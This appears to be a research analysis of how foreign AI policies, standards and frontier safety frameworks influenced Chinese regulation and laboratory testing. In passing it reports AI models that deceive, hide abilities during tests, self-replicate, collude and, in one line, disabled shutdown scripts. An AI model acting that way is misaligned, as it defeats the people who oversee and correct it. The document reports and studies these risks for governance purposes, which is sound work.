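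Foreign comparison figured in the debate mostly as a worry about falling behind. Sheehan lists China's global standing in AI among the considerations shaping the response to ChatGPT, and describes a continuing argument over how to reconcile information control with technological leadership. This is closer to competition than to learning, since it gave officials a reason to relax the draft but no model for what to write instead.

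The final measures call for "inclusive and prudent, categorized and graded" supervision, which the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) thought "may be inspired" by the four risk levels in the draft EU AI Act. Unlike the European draft, which defined its levels, the Chinese measures left the categories to later rules. "Inclusive and prudent" also has a Chinese precedent, because Tencent had asked for "tolerant and prudent" regulation in its report three years earlier. European influence is plausible, but the only evidence for it is Han Kun's guess from the finished text.

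### Labels on AI-generated content

The labelling rule that took effect on September 1, 2025 developed from earlier Chinese rules. The November 2019 regulation, which followed the uproar over Zao, already required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information" made with deep learning. The deep synthesis rule extended this by requiring providers to put a digital watermark in everything they generated and add a visible label wherever the content might mislead people.

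The main novelty in 2025 was procedural. A national standard with the technical details came into force on the same day as the regulation. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who called this a "pioneering breakthrough", and the paper mentions no foreign model. Many countries were discussing watermarks by then, so Chinese drafters surely knew of foreign proposals. But to show borrowing, a researcher would have to find something in the 2025 rule that appears in a foreign text and not in the Chinese rules of 2019 and 2022.

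### Companion chatbots

The rules on companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, have the closest American parallels of the five. The CAC published a draft on December 27, 2025. It issued the final text with four other agencies on April 10, 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15.

Much of the companion rules' approach resembles earlier Chinese policy. The government already limits how long minors may play video games and requires mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode" that parents can switch on. The 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms banned companies from building systems that get users addicted. Singer and Sheehan describe the companion rules as the first use of these anti-addiction tools on AI systems.

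The sense of urgency came partly from the United States. After a teenager in Florida died by suicide, his mother sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Singer and Sheehan reported in February 2026 that Chinese policy discussions "frequently cite" the case, and that China had not yet had an incident with comparable publicity. They say this attention led TC260 to add "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction" to the second version of its safety framework in September 2025. A foreign event, rather than a foreign regulation, appears to have changed what a Chinese standards body counted as a risk.

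Chinese commentary on the draft supports this account but does not settle it. The lawyers Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei wrote in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026) that media reports of extreme incidents had sped up the demand for regulation, but they did not name a country. Such incidents also happened outside America. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University in Shanghai, in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), also recounts the suicide of a Belgian man in 2023 after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot.

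The drafters may also have borrowed an American remedy, but this is harder to establish. California's governor signed a companion-chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025, about two months before the Chinese draft. Both texts provide for telling users they are talking to a machine, reminding them to take breaks, and directing people at risk of self-harm towards help. Singer and Sheehan write that the similarities "might not be a coincidence", since China's AI policy community follows American regulation closely and often adapts what it finds useful.

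The details are weaker evidence of borrowing. California requires a break reminder every three hours for users known to be minors, while China's comes after two hours and applies to everyone. A matching interval would have made the case much stronger. TC260 had named the risk before California's SB 243 was signed, though the bill had been public since January 2025. New York had passed a similar law earlier in the year, so even a borrowed reminder could have come from there. No drafter has publicly named SB 243 as a source.

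The text of the rules doesn't show whether they drew on foreign law either. Article 1 of the final version names only Chinese laws and regulations as the rules' basis, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation. The omission of foreign law means little, because the article's purpose is to state the CAC's legal authority, which no California statute could supply.

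On addiction, the Chinese draft was closer to California's original bill than to the version that passed. According to Xin, the original bill would have required companies to take steps against rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. Legislators removed that clause after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify it. They also removed a requirement for outside audits. The Chinese draft forbade companies to make dependence a design goal. This prohibition is broader and worded differently, and China's own history with video games is enough to explain it.

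The final Chinese text moved closer to California's rules in some ways and further from them in others. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) lists the changes. The draft had required a human employee to take over a conversation when a user spoke clearly of suicide, which neither California nor New York requires. The final version instead calls for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. It also exempts tutoring bots and office assistants. The newsletter attributes the softening to what companies could manage at scale, and nothing suggests that officials were trying to match California.

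For children, the final rules go well beyond the American laws. They forbid companies to offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, whereas the draft would have allowed emotional companionship services with a guardian's consent. Xin notes that officials dropped the draft's ban on chatbots that imitate an elderly user's family. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that around the day the rules took effect, the country's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down the personas that users had built.

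Enforcement differs too. California's SB 243 lets people harmed by a chatbot sue the company, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. In China, a company must submit a safety assessment to provincial regulators, and app stores must check for that filing before listing the product. If Chinese drafters did read SB 243, they adopted at most some of its safeguards, and not its reliance on lawsuits.

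### How Chinese institutes follow American policy

An American law's influence on Chinese rules depends partly on whether someone has explained the law in Chinese. Several kinds of organisation do this. Sheehan singles out an institute at Tsinghua University for reports that draw lessons from algorithm governance abroad and recommend what China should do. Companies also do it, as Tencent did in its survey of deepfake bills, and they choose the lessons with their own interests in mind.

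Some of these readers study American laws closely. Xin's article, for example, compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws on transparency, addiction, privacy, crisis response and enforcement, and translates key clauses into Chinese. It follows SB 243 from its first version through the legislative committees' analyses and identifies the lobby groups that opposed particular clauses. Xin argues that American law treats the chatbot as a neutral tool and leaves users to look after themselves, and that California gave up useful protections under pressure from industry.

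In July 2026 Xin and seven colleagues at Fudan published *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026), a report on how the United States governs AI companions. It opens with the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin's *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), published in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, uses foreign experience to suggest improvements to the rules China had just adopted. It recommends a clearer definition of the services covered, separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and a risk assessment in advance.

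All three publications appeared too late to have influenced the December 2025 draft. They show that Chinese scholars can analyze an American state law in detail within months, and that regulators will be able to draw on such analyses when they next revise the rules.

The CAC regularly consults outside experts because it knows a great deal about controlling online content but has fewer specialists in AI. Sheehan found that drafters may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. Some comment or write commissioned reports, and a few draft parts of the text. The expert who mentioned New York's directory was taking part in such a consultation.

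Whom the CAC consults depends on which of its dozen or more bureaus is drafting the rule, because each bureau chief has a network of favoured advisers. Sheehan infers the responsible bureau from the address for public comments. By that method, the CAC's legal bureau drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, and its cybersecurity coordination bureau drafted those on generative AI. For companion chatbots, the CAC's notice (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) directed comments to the bureau for network management technology. A bureau that mostly consults engineers might never hear about a California statute, even if a law professor nearby has already translated it.

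## How do technical standards carry risk concepts across?

The CAC's 2023 rules require companies to keep a chatbot's output lawful and accurate, but they don't specify how to check this. TC260 supplies the checks in documents full of lists, numbers and definitions. These are easier to trace than a general legal duty because two drafting groups are unlikely to arrive at the same long list by chance.

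### Who does the drafting

A Chinese national standard starts as a project proposal. Once the authorities approve it, TC260 invites organisations to join a drafting group, publishes a draft for comment, revises it and sends it for review. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issue the final text. GB/T 45654, the standard for generative AI services, was published eleven months after its public draft.

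CSET's translation of the final version lists 41 drafting organisations, starting with the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre. The list also includes Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

Under China's Foreign Investment Law, foreign-funded companies are entitled to an equal role in standard-setting, and in 2016 TC260 let Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM help draft cybersecurity standards. But none of these companies is among the 41 listed drafters of the standard, or the 35 listed for the February 2024 document it is based on. They may still have commented on the drafts, since the lists cover only drafters.

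Foreign ideas therefore probably reached these texts mainly through what Chinese drafters read and whom they met. Some of the drafters work with foreigners. Five people named on GB/T 45654, from Lenovo, MiniMax, Zhongguancun Laboratory and the China University of Political Science and Law, are also listed as contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the group behind that report. It describes NIST's framework and TC260's in the same passage, but it came out seven months after the standard, too late to have influenced it.

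At NIST, government staff write the text and outsiders comment on it. Congress required NIST to produce the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST asked for ideas in July 2021, held workshops, published two drafts in 2022 and issued the final version in January 2023. Anyone could comment, including foreigners, and NIST heard from more than 240 organisations. For its generative AI profile, a supplement published in July 2024, NIST also set up a public working group that more than 2,500 people joined.

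### The numbers in TC260-003

The national standard is based on TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), from February 2024. Under this document, a company should compile at least 10,000 keywords for spotting forbidden content and update them weekly. The company also needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, plus a separate bank of 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and another of 500 that it should answer.

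The company then checks its training data and its chatbot against fixed pass rates. In the table, "clean" means free of the listed risks.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the total | At least 98% clean |
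| The chatbot's answers | 1,000 questions for each of three methods: manual, keyword and classifier | At least 90% clean |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

A chatbot can pass the main test even if 100 of its 1,000 answers contain a listed risk. It must also refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 permitted ones. These rates are required, but the sizes of the keyword list and the main question bank are only recommended and don't affect the overall result.

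The 31 risks come from Chinese law. TC260 evidently based the checklist on Article 4 of the CAC's 2023 interim measures. That article forbids types of content ranging from subverting state power to spreading false information, then lists eight grounds of discrimination, from ethnicity to health. TC260-003 repeats both lists in the same order, then covers the article's clauses on business ethics, personal rights and accuracy. An American reader would recognise copyright infringement and privacy violations among the risks, but these also appear in Article 4.

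The source of the percentages is less clear. Most were already in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), and neither version explains why the hand-checked data must be 96% clean rather than 95%. Factories have long used samples and pass rates to control quality, so the drafters need not have taken the idea from a foreign AI test. TC260-003 lists only one outside document as a normative reference, a Chinese glossary of security terms.

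China's own content rules are enough to explain TC260's test for excessive refusal. A company could most easily avoid political mistakes by having its chatbot refuse anything political. But TC260 wants chatbots to answer questions about China's political system, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", and the test would catch a chatbot that refused them all. The test could still have been borrowed from the United States, because American developers also worry about chatbots that decline harmless requests.

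American policy may also have prompted one clause without serving as its model. Six days after the October 2023 draft came out, Washington tightened its chip export controls. TC260 then added an instruction to assess whether supplies of chips, software and computing power were secure, with a focus on continuity. The clause was still in the May 2024 draft of the national standard but is not in the final version.

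GB/T 45654 keeps most of the numbers, though TC260 moved the keyword list, question banks and refusal rates to an appendix marked "for reference". The May 2024 draft, which CSET also translated, had moved the 90% pass rate for answers there too, but the final version returned it to the main requirements. TC260 also dropped the exact number of forbidden inputs after which a company should suspend a user, and added checks for hidden backdoors and rules for models that run on a user's own device.

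### The passage on longer-term risks

One sentence in TC260-003, largely unrelated to Article 4, tells companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also tells them to consider whether people could use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

This passage looks more like it was borrowed from abroad. It was not in the draft of October 11, 2023. On October 30, President Biden signed an executive order that covered weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that evade human control through deception. Two days later, China and the United States joined a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain. In July, the White House had already published a set of company commitments that mentioned self-replication.

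The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing launched a week after the draft, is a possible Chinese source too. It called for keeping AI under human control and stopping terrorists from misusing it. The passage in TC260-003 is too short to match with any one of these texts, so foreign influence is plausible but unproven.

The passage also had little practical effect, because it is in chapter 4 and the assessment that companies submit covers chapters 5 to 8. The 31 risks do not include self-replication or help with making weapons, so a company could meet every assessed requirement without asking its chatbot any questions about pathogens.

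The passage was gone from the May 2024 draft of the national standard, eleven weeks later, and it did not return. TC260 gave no reason in the text. A likely reason is that China's drafting rules require committees to include only verifiable requirements, and it is hard to verify that a company is paying close attention. The new draft's overview also focused on problems that generative AI services "currently face". TC260 returned to loss of control and weapons that September in its safety framework, which did not have to set testable requirements.

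### A White House definition in a Chinese framework

The first version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) contains much stronger evidence of borrowing. Under the heading "misuse of dual-use items and technologies", it warns of serious risks to national, economic and public health security. One example is AI that lowers the skill needed to obtain missiles or nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, so that "non-experts" could "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" them.

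Biden's executive order had defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that could pose a serious risk to security, national economic security or public health. Its first example was a model that made it easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The next example in both texts is a cyberattack that automatically finds and exploits vulnerabilities in "a wide range of potential targets".

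The shared wording almost certainly came from Washington, although TC260 credits only the Global AI Governance Initiative. The order was public more than ten months before the framework came out. Two groups worried about amateurs making weapons would be very unlikely to independently choose the same four verbs in the same order, name the same three kinds of harm, and follow them with the same description of a cyberattack. A translator might have borrowed the English phrase about non-experts, but that would not explain the other matches. The drafters may have found the order's definition second-hand, since other American documents repeated it.

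TC260 added missiles to the definition, left out radiological weapons and put loss of control in a separate entry. In the American order, the definition helped determine which developers had to report to the government, whereas in TC260's framework it is one item in a list of risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, four months after its language appeared in the Chinese government-backed framework.

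Another proposal in the framework is harder to trace. TC260 suggested registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passed "a certain threshold", without giving a number. Biden's order had set a reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations, and the EU's AI Act also used a computing threshold, so the idea could have come from either.

### How the framework compares with NIST's

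NIST built its main framework around four functions for organisations to carry out: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework also describes seven qualities of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy and fairness, and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. TC260 started its framework with a list of risks, divided into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use, and paired each with countermeasures. NIST's generative AI profile also lists risks, 12 in all, so it is easier to compare with TC260's framework than NIST's main framework is.

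| Risk | NIST's generative AI profile (July 2024) | TC260's framework 1.0 (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or design capabilities | Less expertise needed for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and missiles |
| False answers | "Confabulation" | Hallucination, under "unreliable output" |
| Security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on the AI itself | The same, with separate entries for theft, poisoned data and backdoors |
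| Bias | Harmful bias and uniform outputs | Discrimination, including by ethnicity, religion, nationality and region |
| Personal data | Data privacy | Illegal collection and leaks |
| Intellectual property | A category of its own | Part of the data and content risks |
| Disinformation | Information integrity | Content that threatens "ideological security", and "cognitive warfare" |
| Harmful content | Two categories, for violent or hateful and for obscene or abusive content | Harmful content, and help with terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs |
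| Suppliers | Poorly checked outside components | Flaws passed on through reused models, and foreign export restrictions |
| Users' reliance on AI | Over-reliance and emotional attachment | No category, but advice against addiction and complete reliance |
| Environment | Environmental impacts | No category |
| Loss of control | No category | AI that gathers resources, copies itself and tries to seize control |

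Most of the overlap is weak evidence of borrowing. Hallucination, bias and leaks of personal data were well-known problems by 2024, and any competent committee would have listed them. Even on weapons, TC260's wording is closer to the executive order's than to the NIST profile's. TC260-003 also mentioned biological and chemical weapons in February 2024, two months before NIST published a draft of the profile.

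TC260 went further than NIST on loss of control. NIST limited its profile to risks for which evidence already existed and left out "speculative" ones from more advanced future systems. TC260 included a section on AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future", which it cannot have taken from the profile. In that section, TC260 also warns that AI may become self-aware, which American policy documents rarely treat as a danger in itself. TC260 may have combined foreign safety research with popular ideas about AI.

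### What later versions added

TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 15, 2025. Some commentary makes the framework's treatment of extreme risks sound newer than it was. Sheehan and Singer describe removing sensitive weapons data from training material as one of version 2.0's countermeasures, but version 1.0 already included it. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology credited version 2.0 with bringing existential risks into policy considerations. Yet Hong is also listed as a drafter of TC260-003, which had warned about self-replicating AI and biological weapons a year and a half earlier.

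Version 2.0 explained the weapons risk in more detail, warning that extremist groups might obtain dangerous knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI system looks up outside documents before answering. Sheehan and Singer say this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI model inevitably involves knowledge with both peaceful and military uses.

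To address loss of control, TC260 proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and said humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. NIST had already called for ways to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves contrary to its intended use in its 2023 framework. But an off switch is an obvious remedy in any country, so the similarity is weak evidence that TC260 borrowed the idea from NIST.

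TC260 gave much more attention in Version 2.0 to open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Version 1.0 had noted that flaws in a base model could spread to the products built on it. Version 2.0 applied this to open models and added that criminals could use them to train malicious models. American officials had been debating the same risks, but Sheehan and Singer attribute the change to the rapid spread of open models from Chinese developers. As a countermeasure, TC260 recommended only stronger assessment of how flaws spread from open models.

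Version 2.0 also added a category for wider social effects. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, these include job losses, threats to education and innovation, and pressure on energy and other resources. NIST's profile already covered the environment, but in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from its risk framework.

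Version 2.0 of TC260's framework introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", based on a system's intelligence, use and scale. NIST's framework has no such levels. After releasing version 1.0, TC260 took only four months to draft a plan for the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help turn the risk levels into a formal standard. Sheehan and Singer expect China to move from general guidance to binding tools much faster than the United States.

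People who worked on version 2.0 described it as partly international. Hong told China Daily that it aligned China further with international norms, including "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI". A CNCERT/CC official made a similar claim about global trends in a news release quoted by China Daily. Both comments could be read as acknowledging foreign influence, but neither names a source, and China benefits from appearing in step with the world. "Trustworthy AI" is central to NIST's framework, but the EU used the term earlier, and CAICT, the Chinese state research academy, published a white paper on it in 2021.

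Sheehan and Singer think TC260 wrote the framework mainly for Chinese officials and developers, even though it has an English translation. The framework was released during a domestic cybersecurity event, not at the UN General Assembly the following week, and its first version had already led to Chinese standards. If they are right, the passages on weapons and loss of control are more than diplomatic gestures.

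Version 1.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* listed loss of control as a future danger. The 2026 edition, version 3.0, describes models that had already disabled their shutdown scripts.

### Copying through international standards

The clearest case of copying had no direct American source. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts to working groups, comment on drafts and vote. The American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat, and Beijing hosted its first meeting in April 2018. A draft generally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

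China can use the resulting ISO text in three ways. It can adopt the text as an identical standard, with only minor editorial changes allowed, or as a modified standard, in which any technical differences must be identified and explained. It can also write a standard that draws on the ISO text but is not equivalent to it.

SC 42's standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. China adopted it in 2024 as GB/T 45081-2024, marked "identical". This is copying in Dolowitz and Marsh's sense. The Chinese standard names its source, so we can trace the link without comparing phrases or interviewing drafters. GB/T 45654, by contrast, lists only Chinese documents in its bibliography.

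ISO/IEC 42001 mostly carries across a management method. It requires organisations to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit themselves and correct their failures. The standard sets no pass rate for a chatbot and does not define which capabilities are too dangerous. A company could be certified without testing whether its model helps people make weapons, if its own risk assessment did not call for it.

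Chinese experts also help write the international standards. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that Chinese academics want their country to take an active part in international organisations and promote common rules for AI. Chinese government guidelines from July 2024, translated by CSET, cover both domestic and international standards and set a goal for China to help develop more than 20 international ones by 2026. When China adopts an SC 42 standard, Chinese and American experts may therefore both have helped write it.

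International standards can also make the United States and China look as if they have copied each other. NIST adapted its definition of risk from ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management, and China adopted an identical version of the guide as GB/T 24353-2022. If a Chinese AI standard and a NIST document defined risk in the same way, both could have taken the definition from ISO.

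## How did frontier safety frameworks and dangerous-capability tests reach Chinese laboratories?

In 2023, American developers began to state in writing which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Anthropic developed its Responsible Scaling Policy with METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, and published it that September. METR published a general proposal for such policies the same month. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework late that year, according to *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

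The analyst Holden Karnofsky calls these policies "if-then commitments". The "if" is a dangerous capability, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, and the "then" is a safeguard that the company must have in place. Companies use dangerous-capability tests to check whether a model has reached the "if". Karnofsky argued that people could accept such a commitment without agreeing on how soon the danger would arrive. That should make it easier for a Chinese laboratory to adopt the format, since it would not have to share Anthropic's view of the future.

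### What Chinese laboratories knew in 2024

In the spring of 2024, Chinese laboratories knew about the American tests but showed little sign of running their own. The evidence comes from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The team read 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, line by line in the original languages. They labelled 430 relevant passages by risk or type of governance, using categories adapted from a CSET database. Two researchers then separately graded the overlap between the countries on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

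One comparison of American and Chinese laboratories rated their overlap on dangerous capabilities as moderate. American laboratories described their tests in technical reports and safety policies. A Tencent white paper referred to these tests, so the company knew of them. Baichuan, a Chinese developer, published tests of its model's general abilities and alignment but not of its dangerous capabilities.

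The closest Chinese equivalent was a CAICT benchmark that covered hazardous chemicals, which CAICT grouped with gambling and pornography as content a chatbot should not produce. American evaluators instead asked whether a model made a weapon easier to build than an ordinary internet search did.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as awareness without systematic adoption. The contrast between Chinese and American companies is probably exaggerated by the sample. Siddiqui and colleagues used 13 documents from a wide range of Chinese firms but only three American ones, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were among the developers most committed to this kind of testing. They could also see only what companies published.

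### Three rounds of promises

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, are among the 20 signatories. The signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish their safety frameworks.

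By December 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a frontier AI safety policy, and neither had five other signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 published policies, including those of South Korea's Naver and the Emirati company G42, but none from China.

The safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 came from the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes them as closely mirroring the Seoul text. Both call for risk assessment before release and testing throughout a model's life. But the Chinese companies did not promise to set a threshold for holding a model back, the central part of an if-then commitment. If the alliance worked from the Seoul text, it left out the most demanding part, as Acharya's theory of localization would predict.

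The China AI Safety and Development Association reissued the commitments in July 2025 with a new clause on the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Five more companies signed, but DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, did not. The *South China Morning Post* reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results. Whether a company signed is therefore a poor guide to what it tests.

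### How the Shanghai framework works

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the first full Chinese counterpart to the American frameworks. They intended it as a model for other developers to adopt, and published a second version a year later.

The framework has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk and governing the whole process. The thresholds are either red lines or yellow lines. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, such as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to such an outcome.

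Evaluators draw these lines by considering where people will use the model (the deployment environment), who or what might cause harm with it (the threat source), and what it can do (the enabling capability). Suppose a model is good at finding the mistakes that make biology experiments fail. If the developer offers it only through a website with identity checks and filters, stronger safeguards may be enough. But if anyone can download the model, users can remove the filters, which makes the same ability more dangerous.

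The evaluators then place the model in one of three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model normally and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, developers should suspend its development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to open-weight models in a November companion, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, and add society's resilience as a fourth consideration. They consider a model over the threshold when its danger exceeds what society can absorb, so better screening of DNA orders, for example, could make the same model acceptable. They ask for a "holistic judgment" on all four considerations rather than a separate test for each. This is realistic, but it makes the threshold harder to check because two careful evaluators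 could put the same model in different zones.

### What the Shanghai tests found

Shanghai AI Lab applied the method in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which tested 18 models available by July 10, 2025. Eight came from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, nine from American companies, and one from the French company Mistral. The models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, and 13 were open.

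| Area | What the laboratory looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into practice servers and producing working attacks | All models green |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, help with laboratory problems, refusal of dangerous requests | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models yellow |
| Deception | Lying under pressure, or hiding abilities during a test | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
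| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents working together on fraud | No zone assigned |

Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. No model reached a red zone, but newer models tended to get worse safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

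The green results are weak evidence about the most capable American systems of the time, because the laboratory tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but not the larger Claude Opus 4, and from OpenAI's newer reasoning models it tested only the small o4-mini. In May 2025, Anthropic had turned on stronger protections for Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. Two months later, the Shanghai evaluators faced the same kind of doubt over biology and chemistry. They did not control the models, so they could only report the doubt and call for more detailed study.

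The February 2026 update of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers five of the seven areas, leaving out biology and chemistry as well as collusion. It has harder cyberattack scenarios and examines how AI agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. The laboratory also tested ways to reduce the risks, which brings the work closer to the "then" half of an if-then commitment.

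### What came from abroad

The Shanghai researchers acknowledged their foreign sources more openly than TC260 did. Their 2025 report cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when it introduces the idea of frontier risks, along with a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous-capability tests. For biological risks, the framework recommends two American sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. The laboratory measured most general abilities with a Chinese platform, OpenCompass, but also used Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute that is suited to testing AI agents.

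Borrowing is well established here because timing, documented use and acknowledgement all support it. In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, this was a combination of American risk categories, British software and Chinese additions. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese evaluators were converging with American and British ones on both risks and methods. British influence goes beyond software, since Concordia AI says it shares the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit's focus on risks from the most capable models.

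Some parts of the framework have no American source. Its six stages resemble general risk management more than they do Anthropic's policy. Tse and colleagues cite IEC/ISO 31010, an international standard on assessing risk, whereas an Oxford study found that company frameworks generally ignored the risk-management literature. Another possible source is a February 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues, which adapted practices from aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI.

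The Shanghai laboratory's idea of testing for persuasion could have come from either country. OpenAI included persuasion in its 2023 framework, and Siddiqui and colleagues found little Chinese concern about it as a dangerous capability in 2024, which suggests that the idea came from abroad. But Chinese regulators have long worried about algorithms that can sway public opinion. The Chinese researchers were also testing for persuasion after OpenAI had dropped it from its thresholds, which by April 2025 covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

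The frameworks have also diverged on when developers should stop. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Tse and colleagues still call for suspending the release of any red-zone model, which is easier for them because most of the models affected would be other developers'.

### From guidance to a delayed release

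Chinese organisations now run many more tests than they did in 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. The same issue covers version 2.0 of the CAICT benchmark, which previously grouped chemicals with gambling. CAICT has invited companies to register for its 2026 assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in Beijing published a separate set of frontier-risk tests, *ForesightSafety Bench*.

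CAICT's researchers had already gone beyond testing for forbidden content in November 2025, when they tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk. Among other things, they measured how often an amateur could get complete attack code, which is much closer to the American question of how much a model helps someone do harm. Their report also refers to risk-assessment frameworks from the EU, Britain and major AI developers.

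Most of these testers do not decide whether to release a model, and the companies that make that decision have been slower to report results. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluations. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave failing grades to DeepSeek and to two non-Chinese companies, xAI and Mistral.

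Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.AI, went further in August 2026. It normally lets people download its models, but it initially held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. The model was almost as good at hacking as American systems, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, then other users got access, and Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

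An American proposal may have influenced Z.AI's decision to delay. Two weeks earlier, Thinking Machines Lab had published a proposal for releasing open models safely, which Tse and colleagues cite when they recommend opening access in stages. But researchers had been discussing gradual release for years, and Z.AI had an obvious reason to be careful with a model that could attack the world's software. The delay shows that a Chinese developer let a dangerous capability affect a release, but the source of the idea remains unclear.

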